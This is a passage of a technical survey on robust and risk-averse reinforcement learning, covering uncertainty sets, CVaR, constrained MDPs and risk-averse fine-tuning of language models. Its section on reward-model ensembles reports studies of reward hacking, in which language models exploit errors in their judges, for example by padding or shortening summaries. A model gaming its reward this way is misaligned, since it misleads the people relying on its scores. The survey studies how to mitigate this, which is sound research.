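The pessimism fades as evidence accumulates, as it should, but someone has to drive the 10,000 trips to gather that evidence. A robust robot avoids the shortcut from the start, so it learns nothing about it and stays pessimistic permanently. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter make a related criticism of work on robust decision processes. This work assumes that the agent knows the transition probabilities about equally well everywhere, which requires the agent to have already visited the failures it is supposed to avoid.

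Data-based sets also grow with the size of the problem. Suppose a model has 1,000 uncertain probabilities and the designer wants 95% confidence in all of them together. A simple correction requires 99.995% confidence in each. With 10 accidents in 1,000 trips, this raises the upper limit from 1.7% to about 2.9%, and the shortcut's value falls below −4. A rectangular adversary then sets all 1,000 probabilities to their limits at once, although the chance that every estimate is wrong by that much in the same direction is negligible. The guarantee still holds, but the guaranteed value may be far below anything the agent will experience.

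### Someone else at the controls

In Klima and colleagues' Q(κ), an adversary takes over with probability κ at each step. One can read this as a robust problem whose uncertainty set contains every world in which something else picks the agent's action on a share κ of its steps. The size of the set then depends only on κ, which an engineer may be able to estimate from the failure records of a motor or a radio link. Like Gaskett's method, Q(κ) does not protect against a chance accident on the shortcut.

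Klima and colleagues define a more general version. The designer lists the possible controllers and the probability that each is in charge, and the agent scores the next state by the weighted average of what each controller would do there:

V(s′) = Σ p(σ) Σ σ(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′)

The outer sum is over controllers σ and the inner sum is over actions. A controller can be an attacker that picks the worst action, or a fault that picks at random. The rule calculates the effect of an attack from the agent's own action values. Unlike an agent that uses Q̂-learning, the agent can therefore become cautious without ever having been attacked.

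Klima and colleagues also tested their methods during learning, in the same cliff and puddle worlds, under three conditions: every action worked, 10% of actions were random, or an adversary chose 10% of them. They compared average returns over the first 100 runs and over 100,000 runs, with κ = 0.1. In the first 100 runs, their methods did better than the standard ones, most clearly under attack. Over 100,000 runs, their methods beat Q-learning and did at least as well as Expected SARSA. Expected SARSA is the harder comparison because it scores actions by the policy the agent is actually following, including its random exploratory moves, which already makes it somewhat cautious.

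This caution can lengthen the robot's path. In the puddle world, ordinary Q-learning found a path of 6 steps. The path was also 6 steps at κ = 0.01, but it was 8 at κ = 0.1, so the robot scores 2 points less on every run in which nothing goes wrong.

### Planning from limited data

Often there is no simulator and no chance to experiment, only a record of past steps. The uncertainty set can then be every environment consistent with the record. This set is far too large, because it allows anything to happen in unvisited states. In *Towards Min Max Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Fonteneau, Murphy and colleagues shrink it by assuming smoothness. Taking the same action from two nearby states must give similar rewards and lead to similar next states, within limits set by two numbers the designer supplies, L_ρ for rewards and L_f for movement. Their setting is deterministic, and the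 agent plans a fixed number of steps, T.

Finding the exact worst case is hard even then, so their algorithm calculates a floor beneath it. It strings together recorded steps into an imaginary journey. Where one recorded step ends at a point y and the next begins at a slightly different point x, the algorithm subtracts a penalty for the gap:

floor = Σ [r_t − L_(T−t) × distance(y_(t−1), x_t)], where L_N = L_ρ (1 + L_f + … + L_f^(N−1))

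Here y_(−1) is the real starting point. The penalty is the largest change the jump could cause in the remaining rewards, so early jumps are penalized more than late ones. The algorithm then searches for the sequence of steps with the highest lower bound. Its running time grows with the square of the number of records.

With T = 10, L_ρ = 2 and L_f = 1, a gap of 0.1 lowers the floor by 2 points at the first step and by 0.2 at the last. If L_f is 2, so that small differences in position can double at every step, the same gap at the first step lowers it by 205 points. The floor is then useless over long horizons unless the recorded steps join up almost exactly.

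Fonteneau and colleagues tested the algorithm on a robot that had to get past a puddle to reach an area of high reward. Given records from all over the plane, both their algorithm and a standard method, fitted Q iteration, steered the robot around the puddle. They then deleted every record with a highly negative reward, which left a gap in the data where the puddle was. Fitted Q iteration treated the gap like the puddle-free area around it and sent the robot straight through the water, while the cautious algorithm still steered the robot around it.

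This illustrates the danger of ordinary generalisation well, but the algorithm avoided the puddle only because the data had a gap there. It would have avoided a high-reward area missing from the data in the same way. The guaranteed return was also "rather conservative", even with the full records. The smoothness assumption is the weak point for safety, since a small change of position at a cliff edge has a huge effect. To allow for cliffs, a designer has to set the limits so high that the guaranteed return is of little use.

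### Deferring to a mentor

The methods so far require the designer to know much about what could go wrong. Cohen and Hutter ask what can be proved with much weaker assumptions. Their agent starts with a countable list of possible worlds, gives each a prior probability and updates these probabilities as it observes. As before, it plans for the worst of its most credible worlds, which together cover a share β of its belief. This β is unrelated to the one in Gaskett's method.

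Such an agent would never try anything new, so it has a mentor (a person or a trusted policy) that can act on its behalf. To decide whether to let the mentor act, the agent draws one world and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and calculates the return the mentor would get in that world. It hands over the decision if this return exceeds its own pessimistic value by more than a random margin, or if its pessimistic value is 0, the lowest possible return.

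Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent's own policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the chance of its asking for help falls towards zero. Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. For an event E in a suitable complexity class, the probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

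(1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the agent's initial belief in the true world, and c is the ratio between its belief in a certain "disaster world" and w.

The proof relies on the disaster world, which is identical to the true world until E happens and gives a reward of 0 at every step afterward. Until E happens, the agent cannot distinguish the two worlds by observation, so the ratio of its belief in the disaster world to its belief in the true one stays constant. If β is high enough, the disaster world is always among those the agent considers. Any policy that would cause E therefore has a pessimistic value of 0, and the agent either finds a better policy or asks the mentor. The designer doesn't have to describe E or even think of it. This is an advance on the worst-case criterion, which requires someone to list the bad outcomes.

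However, the agent may have to be extremely pessimistic for the bound to be useful. If c and w are both 0.01, then β = 0.95 gives an upper bound of 500 on the probability, which guarantees nothing. Lowering the bound to 1% requires β = 0.999999. A long period of supervised running would help, because it raises the agent's belief in the true world before it acts alone.

The true world also has to be on the agent's list, and nobody can do the calculations for any list rich enough to make this likely. The results about performance hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent will depend on its mentor. The theorem applies equally to a first catastrophe and a first success, so the agent leaves both to the mentor. But the agent does more than imitate. In Cohen and Hutter's example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0.5, and the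 agent comes to favour the better action.

### The lowest of several reward models

When language models are trained, the reward itself is uncertain. Training against a reward model encourages reward hacking, in which the language model learns to produce answers that score well because of errors in the reward model. A natural precaution is to train several reward models and use the lowest score that any of them gives an answer.

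Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran an early test in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and scored each answer by the lowest of the five scores. To measure true quality, they used a much larger reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. In some runs they mislabelled 25% of the training preferences to imitate human disagreement. They used the scores to choose among up to 12,500 answers from a language model (best-of-n selection) and, separately, to train the language model by reinforcement learning.

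With best-of-n selection, using the lowest of the five reward models' scores prevented reward hacking altogether, while using their mean did not when labels were noisy. Every way of combining the scores improved final quality over a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, using the lowest score reduced reward hacking, but stopping it also required a small penalty for drifting from the original model. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered quality.

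Coste and colleagues note that taking the minimum score across several reward models prevents hacking as long as at least one model does not overrate the answer. They also warn that such a conservative rule can reduce performance. For example, if five models make independent, normally distributed errors, the lowest of their scores falls on average about 1.16 standard deviations below the true value. An original answer worth 3, on which the errors have a standard deviation of 2, then gets a minimum score of about 0.7 on average. A bland answer worth 1.5, with a standard deviation of 0.3, gets about 1.15, so the rule tends to select the worse answer.

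The rule is also rectangular, since it can use a different judge's score for each answer. If one judge scores two answers 1 and 5 and another scores them 5 and 1, both judges' scores average 3, but taking the minimum gives each answer a score of 1.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, got less encouraging results. Using human preference data, they found that taking the minimum of the reward models' scores worked less well than taking the mean, the median or the mean minus the standard deviation. One problem with the minimum is that reward models learn from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so each can add any constant to all its scores for that prompt. A model that adds a large enough constant will never give the lowest score, so it will never affect the minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues changed the training to prevent this.

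Errors that all the judges share are a more serious problem, because if all five scores are too high, the lowest is too high as well. Eisenstein and colleagues found that language models learned to exploit such errors by writing summaries that were too long when trained for quality and too short when trained for factual accuracy. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately were harder to exploit than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, but neither kind prevented exploitation entirely.

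Work from 2026 has clarified both points. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the usual ways of combining scores are cases or approximations of one formula, an exponential utility of the kind described earlier:

score = −c log E[exp(−r/c)]

The average is over the reward models, and c sets the penalty on an adversary for shifting weight towards the harsher ones. A very large c gives the mean, and a c near zero gives the minimum. The minimum is therefore right only for someone who thinks the reward models could be wrong in any direction to any extent. If eight reward models score an answer at 2 and two score it at −2, the mean is 1.2, the minimum is −2, and c = 1 gives −0.46. A common approximation, the mean minus the variance divided by 2c, gives −3.92 at c = 0.25, which is lower than any model's score. *A Unifying Lens*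 is purely theoretical and leaves the designer to choose c, which is the same problem as choosing how large to make the set. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the minimum to a method that trains directly on preferences, by taking the lowest of the rewards that several trained models imply.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no analysis of the judges' scores can reveal an error they all share. If every judge overrates an answer by 3 points, the scores are identical to those accurate judges would give an answer 3 points better. Only outside evidence, such as a checkable solution, can distinguish the two cases. Afrin and Shihab also estimate that a panel of four real reward models provided only about as much independent information as 1.5 judges.

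In their comparison, a small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and five judges scored the answers to select one per problem. Selecting by the minimum score gave a correct answer 13 times, by the mean 12 times, and by the best single judge 9 times. The difference between the minimum and the mean is far too small to show that either is better. The minimum might still be useful in training, which exploits a judge's mistakes more than selecting among finished answers does. But its clearest success, in the experiments of Coste and colleagues, came with simulated preferences, and it has not proved the best rule with human preferences.

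## Risk measures between the average and the worst case

A robot's owner who finds the average too lax and the worst case too strict may prefer a score in between, such as the average over the worst 5% of trips. Banking regulators use such scores, called risk measures, to set how much capital a bank must hold against losses. Some have a single parameter that moves the score from the average to the worst case.

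### Value-at-risk, CVaR and the entropic criterion

Value-at-risk is a threshold in the distribution of returns. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, define it as the highest number z for which the return G has a probability of at most α of falling below z:

VaR_α(G) = max {z : P(G < z) ≤ α}

Heger's α-value is essentially the same quantity (α is again a share of outcomes, not a learning rate). Both depend on how often bad outcomes occur but not on how bad they are.

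Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, depends on both, because it is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. The delivery robot's shortcut returns 10 on 99% of trips and −490 on the other 1%. The worst 5% of trips therefore consist of all the accidents and another 4% on which nothing goes wrong:

CVaR = (0.01 × (−490) + 0.04 × 10) / 0.05 = −90

For any α of at least 1%, the same calculation gives 10 − 5/α. The long way always returns 4, so it scores 4 at every α.

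| α | Shortcut | Long way | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the average) | 5 | 4 | Shortcut |
| 5/6 | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| 0.5 | 0 | 4 | Long way |
| 0.05 | −90 | 4 | Long way |
| 0.01 or less (the worst case) | −490 | 4 | Long way |

The two averages differ by only 1 point, so a little caution is enough to reverse the order. The long way scores higher for every α below 5/6, and even an owner who leaves out only the best fifth of outcomes will choose it.

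CVaR can also be read as a robust problem, because it equals the lowest expected return an adversary can cause by multiplying the probability of any outcome by up to 1/α while keeping the total probability at 1. At α = 0.05 the adversary can raise the chance of an accident from 1% to 20%, and the expected return is again 0.2 × (−490) + 0.8 × 10 = −90. At α = 5/6 it can raise the chance to 1.2%, the accident rate at which the ranking of the actions by ordinary expected return changes.

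The adversary can only multiply probabilities, so extremely unlikely events keep little weight. Even with the one-in-a-million chance of a lorry, the long way scores 3.99 at α = 0.05 and beats the shortcut until α falls to about one in a million. CVaR also responds to the size of a loss. If an accident on the shortcut lost 5 million points, the shortcut's CVaR at α = 0.05 would be about −1 million.

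The result also depends on how many trips a single score covers. Over 100 trips by the shortcut, the CVaR of the total at α = 0.05 is about −724 points, or −7 per trip, because even a bad batch of 100 trips has only three or four accidents. The long way still wins, with 400 points. Over more than about 11,000 trips, the accident rate varies so little between batches that the shortcut wins even at α = 0.05. Scoring many trips together suits a company that can pay for accidents out of its other earnings.

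The entropic criterion is the exponential utility described earlier, written with a positive parameter β:

score = −(1/β) log E[exp(−βG)]

As β approaches 0, the shortcut's score approaches its average of 5, and as β grows, the score approaches −490. The score is 3.5 at β = 0.001, −81 at β = 0.01 and −444 at β = 0.1. The long way scores higher once β exceeds about 0.0007. Designers will usually find α easier to choose than β, because α is a share of outcomes, while the effect of β depends on the units of reward. If all rewards become ten times as large, β must be a tenth as large to give the same choices. With entropic value-at-risk (EVaR), the designer sets α, and β is derived from it. EVaR is much harsher than CVaR, and gives the shortcut a score of about −374 at α = 0.05.

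### Why variance is a poor stand-in for danger

Some methods measure risk by the variance of the return, or by its square root, the standard deviation. A lottery route that returns 0 on 99% of trips and 500 on 1% has the same mean (5) and standard deviation (49.7) as the shortcut, so any score that uses only the mean and the variance ranks the two routes equally. But the shortcut can lose 490 points, while the lottery route never loses any. CVaR at α = 0.05 distinguishes them, because it is 0 for the lottery route and −90 for the shortcut.

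A penalty on variance can favour a route that always earns less reward. When routes are scored by their average minus one standard deviation, the lottery route scores −44.7 and a route that loses 1 point for certain scores −1, although the lottery always does better. A risk measure that can do this is not "coherent", meaning it breaks one of a standard set of axioms. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, make this objection to safety limits that use the mean and standard deviation. The simulated lander that stayed in the air to avoid variance had the same problem.

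If returns are normally distributed, their mean and standard deviation determine the tail, but returns with rare accidents aren't normally distributed. Fitting a normal distribution to the shortcut's returns gives a CVaR of about −98 at α = 0.05, which happens to be close to the true value of −90. At α = 0.01 it gives −128, where the true value is −490.

### A plan that looks worse halfway through

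Unlike the average, the CVaR of the total return cannot be computed by applying CVaR one step at a time. So a plan with the best CVaR today may not have the best CVaR tomorrow, even if nothing unexpected has happened. Researchers call this time inconsistency.

The example that Hau and colleagues use for another purpose shows it well. In everyday terms, someone tosses a fair coin. On tails the agent gets 10 points. On heads it chooses between a safe option, which returns 0, and a gamble, which returns 100 with a probability of 60% and −50 with a probability of 40%. At α = 0.7 the scores are:

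| Time of scoring | Gamble on heads | Safe option on heads | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | −7.14 | 2.86 | Safe option |
| After heads | 14.29 | 0 | Gamble |

Before the toss, a plan to gamble has a 20% chance of −50, a 50% chance of 10 and a 30% chance of 100. The worst 70% consists of the first two outcomes, so the chance of winning 100 does not affect the evaluation. Once the coin has landed heads, the 10-point outcomes are no longer possible. The worst 70% of what remains includes half of the chance of winning 100, so the gamble looks attractive.

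Someone who approves a robot based on its CVaR at the start needs to know which of these rules it will follow. If the robot recalculates at every step with the same α, it will gamble on heads, and its true score at the start is −7.14 instead of 2.86. To get 2.86, it has to stick to a plan that it would reject if it started afresh.

### The counterexample to a popular method

CVaR does have a more complicated step-by-step formula, the CVaR decomposition, in which the risk level changes along the way:

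CVaR_α(G) = min Σ ζ(s) CVaR_α(s)(G | s), where α(s) = α × ζ(s) / p(s)

Here p(s) is the probability of next state s, and an adversary chooses the weights ζ(s), which must add up to 1. No new risk level α(s) may exceed 1. The adversary puts more weight on bad states, but this leaves it less power to distort what happens afterwards. The formula holds for any fixed policy.

In 2015 Chow and colleagues turned it into a method for finding the best policy by adding the current risk level to the state and letting the agent choose the best action for each combination of the two. Because risk levels lie between 0 and 1, a computer can store a grid of them. The method seemed to give the best policy for every α at once, and many later papers built on it.

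Hau and colleagues proved that it can fail no matter how fine the grid is. In the coin example at α = 0.5, let ζ be the weight the adversary puts on heads. The safe option scores 10 − 10ζ, and the gamble scores the larger of 10 − 60ζ and 90ζ − 50.

| Weight on heads | Safe option | Gamble | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6 | −14 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

For each weight, the method takes the value of the better action. It then reports the lowest of these values, 4, as the CVaR. No policy achieves this, because the agent has to choose an action before the adversary chooses the weight. If the agent chooses the safe option, the adversary puts all the weight on heads and the CVaR is 0. If it gambles, the adversary chooses a weight of 0.4 and the CVaR is −14. The best achievable CVaR is therefore 0. The method rates the two actions equally at a weight of 0.6,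 so an agent that follows it might gamble and get −14 instead of the reported 4.

This result contradicts published proofs that the method is optimal, and it affects applications such as motion planning for automated vehicles. A similar formula that other researchers proposed for EVaR gives wrong values even for a fixed policy. Value-at-risk does not have this problem because its decomposition takes a maximum over risk levels instead of a minimum, and the order of two maximums does not affect the result.

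Two years later, Godbout and Durand (2025) explained the failure more generally in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*. They proved that the method never gives a policy a value below its true CVaR, so every error makes the policy look safer than it is. The error appears when the agent's actions depend on the stored risk level. The adversary's worst distortion of whole runs may then require, in some state, a risk level at which the agent would have acted differently, and no sequence of single-step distortions can reproduce it.

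Godbout and Durand also showed that no algorithm can find one policy that is optimal for every α if the policy depends only on the state and the current risk level. In an example with three actions, the best policies for α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach the same state with the same current risk level of 0.5, but each needs a different action there. Godbout and Durand advise training for a chosen level of risk instead.

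### Sound remedies and their costs

One sound method keeps track of the reward earned so far. It uses another formula for CVaR:

CVaR_α(G) = max over z of {z − (1/α) E[max(z − G, 0)]}

The shortfall, max(z − G, 0), is how far the return G falls below a threshold z. For the shortcut at α = 0.05, the best threshold is 10. The expected shortfall is then 0.01 × 500 = 5, which gives 10 − 5/0.05 = −90, as before. Once z is fixed, the expected shortfall is an ordinary average, so the agent can work backwards from the end as long as it knows what it has already earned. The designer repeats the calculation for different thresholds and keeps the best result.

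The agent's choices then depend on its history. Suppose the threshold is 10 and one delivery remains. A robot that has earned nothing will be 6 points short if it takes the long way, but its expected shortfall on the shortcut is 5, so it takes the shortcut. A robot that has already earned 4 points will be 2 points short if it takes the long way, and its expected shortfall on the shortcut is 4.96, so it takes the long way. The robot that is behind takes the greater risk, which may surprise an owner who chose CVaR for safety.

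Rewards above the threshold add no value. For a robot that had already earned 500 points, the two routes would be equally good, because even an accident would leave it with 10. The method is also computationally demanding. Godbout and Durand point out that the accumulated reward is continuous and has no fixed bounds, so it is much harder to store on a grid than a risk level, and each α needs its own solution.

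Other remedies change what the agent optimises:

- **Value-at-risk** has a correct decomposition over risk levels but ignores the size of the losses below its threshold.
- **The entropic criterion** nests exactly if there is no discounting, but the designer has to choose β.
- **Applying CVaR afresh at each step** makes plans consistent over time, but the caution compounds. At α = 0.5 the adversary can double a probability at every step, so over ten steps it can make a sequence of events up to 1,024 times as likely.
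- **Applying CVaR to single rewards** instead of whole returns lets designers keep standard training algorithms. Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, do this by replacing each reward r with t − max(t − r, 0)/α and adjusting the threshold t during training.

The last of these captures a different risk because it pools the rewards from all steps of all runs. If we ignore discounting, it gives the same value to ten runs that each contain one loss of 50 points as to nine runs without losses and one with ten such losses, or 500 points in total. The difference matters for a robot that can survive losing 50 points in a run but not 500.

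### Tests on simulated robots

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022) developed Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*. Its "worst case" is the CVaR of a safety cost that is separate from the reward. The agent maximises its expected return while keeping the average cost over the worst fraction α of runs below a limit. A neural network called the safety critic estimates the whole distribution of future cost. The algorithm gives safety more weight in training when the estimated CVaR is above the limit, and less when it is below.

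Yang and colleagues compared two safety critics. One modeled the distribution as a bell curve and learned only its mean and variance, while the other learned its quantiles and could fit any shape. In PointGoal, a simulated robot had to reach a series of goals without entering hazardous areas or hitting a vase. In CarButton, a car-like robot had to press the right button while avoiding hazards, moving objects and the wrong buttons. The limit was 25 unsafe interactions per run of up to 1,000 steps. For each method, they trained ten agents and tested them on a total of 1,000 runs.

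| Task | Agent | Average return | Average cost | Average cost, worst half of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | No cost limit | 28.85 | 62.77 | 71.59 |
| PointGoal | Quantiles, α = 1 | 15.46 | 23.41 | 28.74 |
| PointGoal | Quantiles, α = 0.5 | 9.23 | 20.80 | 22.60 |
| PointGoal | Bell curve, α = 0.5 | 19.50 | 37.23 | 38.29 |
| CarButton | No cost limit | 21.36 | 201.06 | 247.13 |
| CarButton | Quantiles, α = 1 | 1.40 | 24.02 | 32.34 |
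| CarButton | Quantiles, α = 0.5 | 0.64 | 15.95 | 20.13 |
| CarButton | Bell curve, α = 0.5 | 7.06 | 58.51 | 62.97 |

With the quantile critic, constraining the worst half of costs instead of the average lowered the tail cost by 21% in PointGoal and 38% in CarButton, bringing it under the limit in both. The average return fell by 40% in PointGoal and 54% in CarButton. The CarButton drop matters less than the percentage suggests, because the agent constrained on average cost was already barely doing its job, earning 1.40 points compared with 21.36 for an unrestricted agent.

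The agent trained with the bell-curve critic exceeded the cost limit in both tasks, because the critic underestimated the tail and training stopped pushing the agent to reduce costs. Yang and colleagues reproduced the fault in a simple game about spies, who collect information and leave traces that count as costs. Some spies retired early, so the distribution of total costs had two peaks. At α = 0.1, only the quantile critic kept the tail within its limit. Lowering α, which should make the agent more cautious, made it less safe with the bell-curve critic, whose model of the tail was wrong.

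Later tests show that caution can reduce reward by much less. McCarthy and colleagues trained agents on a shorter version of the PointGoal task with a cost limit of 10, using a revised way of calculating the CVaR. An agent with a limit on average cost earned 35.1 points, and its cost in the worst half of runs was 25.4. Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic at α = 0.5 earned 33.8 points, 4% less, and its cost in the worst half of runs was 8.7, about two thirds lower. The comparison somewhat overstates its advantage because the other agent also missed its own target, with an average cost of 15.5.

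In a simulation of a building's energy supply, lowering the tail cost again greatly reduced the reward. The agent had to keep rooms near a set temperature while drawing little power from the grid, and occasional power cuts made it depend on solar panels and a battery. At α = 0.05, Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic lowered the tail cost from 861 to 700, within the limit of 720, but the reward fell from −606 to −1,418. The improvement in tail cost came mostly from ordinary operation. During power cuts, the share of steps with the wrong temperature fell only from 0.73 to 0.70, and the share of energy demand that went unmet rose from 0.61 to 0.66. An agent can therefore improve its CVaR without being prepared for the rare event its designer had in mind.

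### Risk-averse fine-tuning of language models

For a language model, the possible outcomes are the answers it might give to a prompt. Training on the average score lets many harmless answers make up for a rare harmful one. Chaudhary and colleagues (2024) introduced a method that instead trains the model on its lowest-scoring answers, with α fixed. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a single model that lets the user set α each time.

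The model receives α as an extra input. A small network converts α into a mixture of five learned adjustments to the model's attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text. This adds about 1% to the number of parameters and 8% to the training time. A second small network predicts the threshold z for each prompt and α, and training uses the shortfall formula for CVaR.

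Liu and colleagues ran their main tests on a model with 70 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. The model had to complete film reviews positively, continue text without toxic language, and answer prompts harmlessly. They also used the 2024 method to train separate models at fixed risk levels, and these show the benefits and drawbacks of caution. Higher scores are better in all the results.

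| Task | Answers counted | Trained at α = 0.1 | Trained at α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Worst 20% | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| Film reviews | Worst 80% | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Avoiding toxicity | Worst 20% | −0.105 | −0.292 |
| Avoiding toxicity | Worst 80% | −0.086 | −0.094 |
| Harmlessness | Worst 20% | 8.48 | 5.57 |
| Harmlessness | Worst 80% | 9.14 | 8.74 |

The cautious models did far better on the worst fifth of answers. On the worst 80%, they scored higher on two tasks and lower only on film reviews, by 0.10, where scores had a standard deviation of about 0.25 across repeated training runs. The two higher scores suggest that training at high α had not found the best policy, because a model trained at α = 0.9 should be close to the best possible on the worst 80%. The comparison also omits the best fifth of answers, where a cautious model would be expected to lose most, so it does not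 show that caution has no downside.

The adjustable model nearly matched models trained separately for each risk level. Liu and colleagues trained it at α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested it at the levels in between. On harmlessness it scored 8.54 at α = 0.2 and 9.19 at α = 0.8, against 8.58 and 9.21 for the separate models. An untrained model given the risk level in its prompt scored only 0.98 at α = 0.2.

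This success is consistent with Godbout and Durand's theorem, which rules out a single rule that depends on the state and on a risk level that changes along the way. The adjustable model keeps the user's original α throughout, and its state is the whole text so far, which includes the history that a robot would need to store separately.

The objective takes the worst answers to each prompt and then averages over prompts, which leaves a gap that matters more for safety. If one prompt in 1,000 always leads to a harmful answer, that prompt has a weight of one in 1,000 at every α. A low α therefore protects users against an unlucky answer to an ordinary prompt, but not against a rare prompt that always leads to a harmful answer.

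### Learning about a tail that rarely appears

Estimating CVaR takes far more data than estimating an average. If the robot's owner estimates the shortcut's CVaR at α = 0.05 from 100 trips, the estimate is the average of only the five worst trips.

| Accidents in 100 trips | Probability | Estimated average | Estimated CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 37% | 5 | −90 |
| 2 | 18% | 0 | −190 |

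Each accident moves the CVaR estimate 20 times as far as it moves the average. If there have been no accidents, lowering α doesn't help, because multiplying an estimated probability of 0 by a larger number still gives 0.

Caution during training can also prevent the agent from finding the safe option. McCarthy and colleagues showed this in a maze with two paths to a goal. The short path cost 2, or 20 if a guard was present, the long path always cost 4, and the limit was 5. With a 15% chance of a guard, the short path cost 4.7 on average and met the limit, but its CVaR at α = 0.05 was 20, so a risk-averse agent should have taken the long path. Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic learned to do so in six of ten training runs, but in only three when the chance of a guard was 10%. In the other runs it took neither path to the goal, apparently because it overestimated the cost of the long path and didn't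 explore it enough to correct the estimate.

To fix this, McCarthy and colleagues had the agent explore optimistically, favouring actions during training whose reward might be higher, and whose tail cost might be lower, than its current estimates. It then found the long path in all ten runs with the more frequent guard and in eight of ten with the rarer one. But optimism means trying uncertain actions, and neither version guarantees safety during training. This is acceptable in a simulator, but a real machine would have accidents while the agent learned.

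Language models have a related problem. Standard training directly lowers the probability of a bad answer only when the model produces that answer. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) points out that bad answers therefore receive less correction as training makes them rarer. Training on the worst 5% of answers by simple sampling discards the other 95% and still rarely reaches the most extreme failures, because a one-in-a-million failure makes up only one in 50,000 of the worst 5%.

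Zhao and colleagues trained a second language model to produce low-scoring answers that the main model might still give. Its target was to produce each answer y with a probability proportional to

p(y) × exp(−β r(y))

where p(y) is the main model's probability of giving the answer, r(y) is its reward, and a larger β puts more emphasis on bad answers. The main model then trained on its own answers as usual and also learned to make the second model's answers less likely.

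They first tried this with a small model, a single prompt and answers of at most two tokens (words or parts of words), so that they could calculate the exact probability of an answer containing a word from a list of mostly swear words. With standard training, this probability fell quickly and then levelled off. With the second model, it kept falling and ended much lower, at almost the same average reward.

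Larger tests used models of 135 million and 1 billion parameters and 20,000 training prompts, some designed to provoke bad answers. Each step took about twice the computation of a standard training step, so Zhao and colleagues gave the main model half as many updates. It still achieved a better balance between average performance and the frequency of very low-scoring answers, most clearly when such answers were already rare. It also appeared to resist automated attacks better, although they tested only ten prompts.

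The advantage depended on the main model having nearly finished learning. In settings where it was still improving, the lost updates mattered more, and standard training with twice as many updates did better. If the main model gives very few bad answers at the start, the second model may also have too little to learn from. A capable second model would be dangerous if someone stole or leaked it, because its purpose is to produce harmful text.

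## Judging a path by its worst moment

The methods so far change how an agent scores its return. Safe reinforcement learning more commonly keeps expected return as the objective and limits harm separately. The strictest of these limits apply to the most dangerous moment of a run instead of the total harm over the run.

### Cost budgets

In a constrained Markov decision process, each step has a cost c as well as a reward, and the agent has to keep its expected total cost within a budget ξ:

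maximise E[Σ γ^t r_t] subject to E[Σ γ_c^t c_t] ≤ ξ

Here γ_c is a discount factor for costs. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes this formulation as one of the most popular ways to state a safety requirement. Costs add up just as rewards do, so if both have the same discount, the agent can treat r − λc as a single reward and learn with standard methods. The multiplier λ sets how much weight cost gets relative to reward. The algorithm raises λ when the agent's total cost is above the limit and lowers it when the total is below.

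Because the budget applies to an average, clean runs can pay for a disastrous one. Suppose a warehouse robot makes runs of 1,000 steps, and each step too close to a person costs 1. The designer sets a budget of 5, without discounting, and compares three policies:

| Policy | Average unsafe steps | Runs with an unsafe step | Average of at most 5? | At most 1% of runs fail? | Safe at every step? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
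| 500 unsafe steps in one run in 100 | 5 | 1% | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5 unsafe steps in every run | 5 | 100% | Yes | No | No |
| No unsafe steps | 0 | 0% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three policies meet the budget, and the first two score the same under it. A CVaR limit on cost, like the one Yang and colleagues tested, would rule out the first policy at the same threshold of 5, because its worst 5% of runs average 100 unsafe steps.

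Averaging over starting states can also hide a danger, as Ma, Guan and colleagues point out in *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021). If a car has ten equally likely starting positions, and always crashes from one and never from the others, it averages 0.1 crashes per run. A limit of 0.1 on the average allows this, and the average doesn't show which position leads to the crashes. Ma and colleagues therefore set a separate limit for each starting state and train a neural network to output a penalty weight λ(s) for each. This weight grows without bound in states where no policy can meet the limit, so it also identifies those states. But each limit still applies to an expected sum, so safe runs from a given state can offset unsafe ones.

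### Limits on ever failing and limits at every step

A designer can instead limit the probability that a run ever becomes unsafe:

P(some state in the run is unsafe) ≤ ξ

This counts each failed run once, however long it stays unsafe. The probability is hard to optimise directly because it isn't a sum over steps. Wachi and colleagues describe a common workaround based on the fact that the probability of at least one unsafe step never exceeds the expected number of unsafe steps. Keeping the expected number below 0.01 therefore guarantees that at most 1% of runs fail. This limit can be far too strict. The first policy in the table fails in only 1% of runs, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 5.

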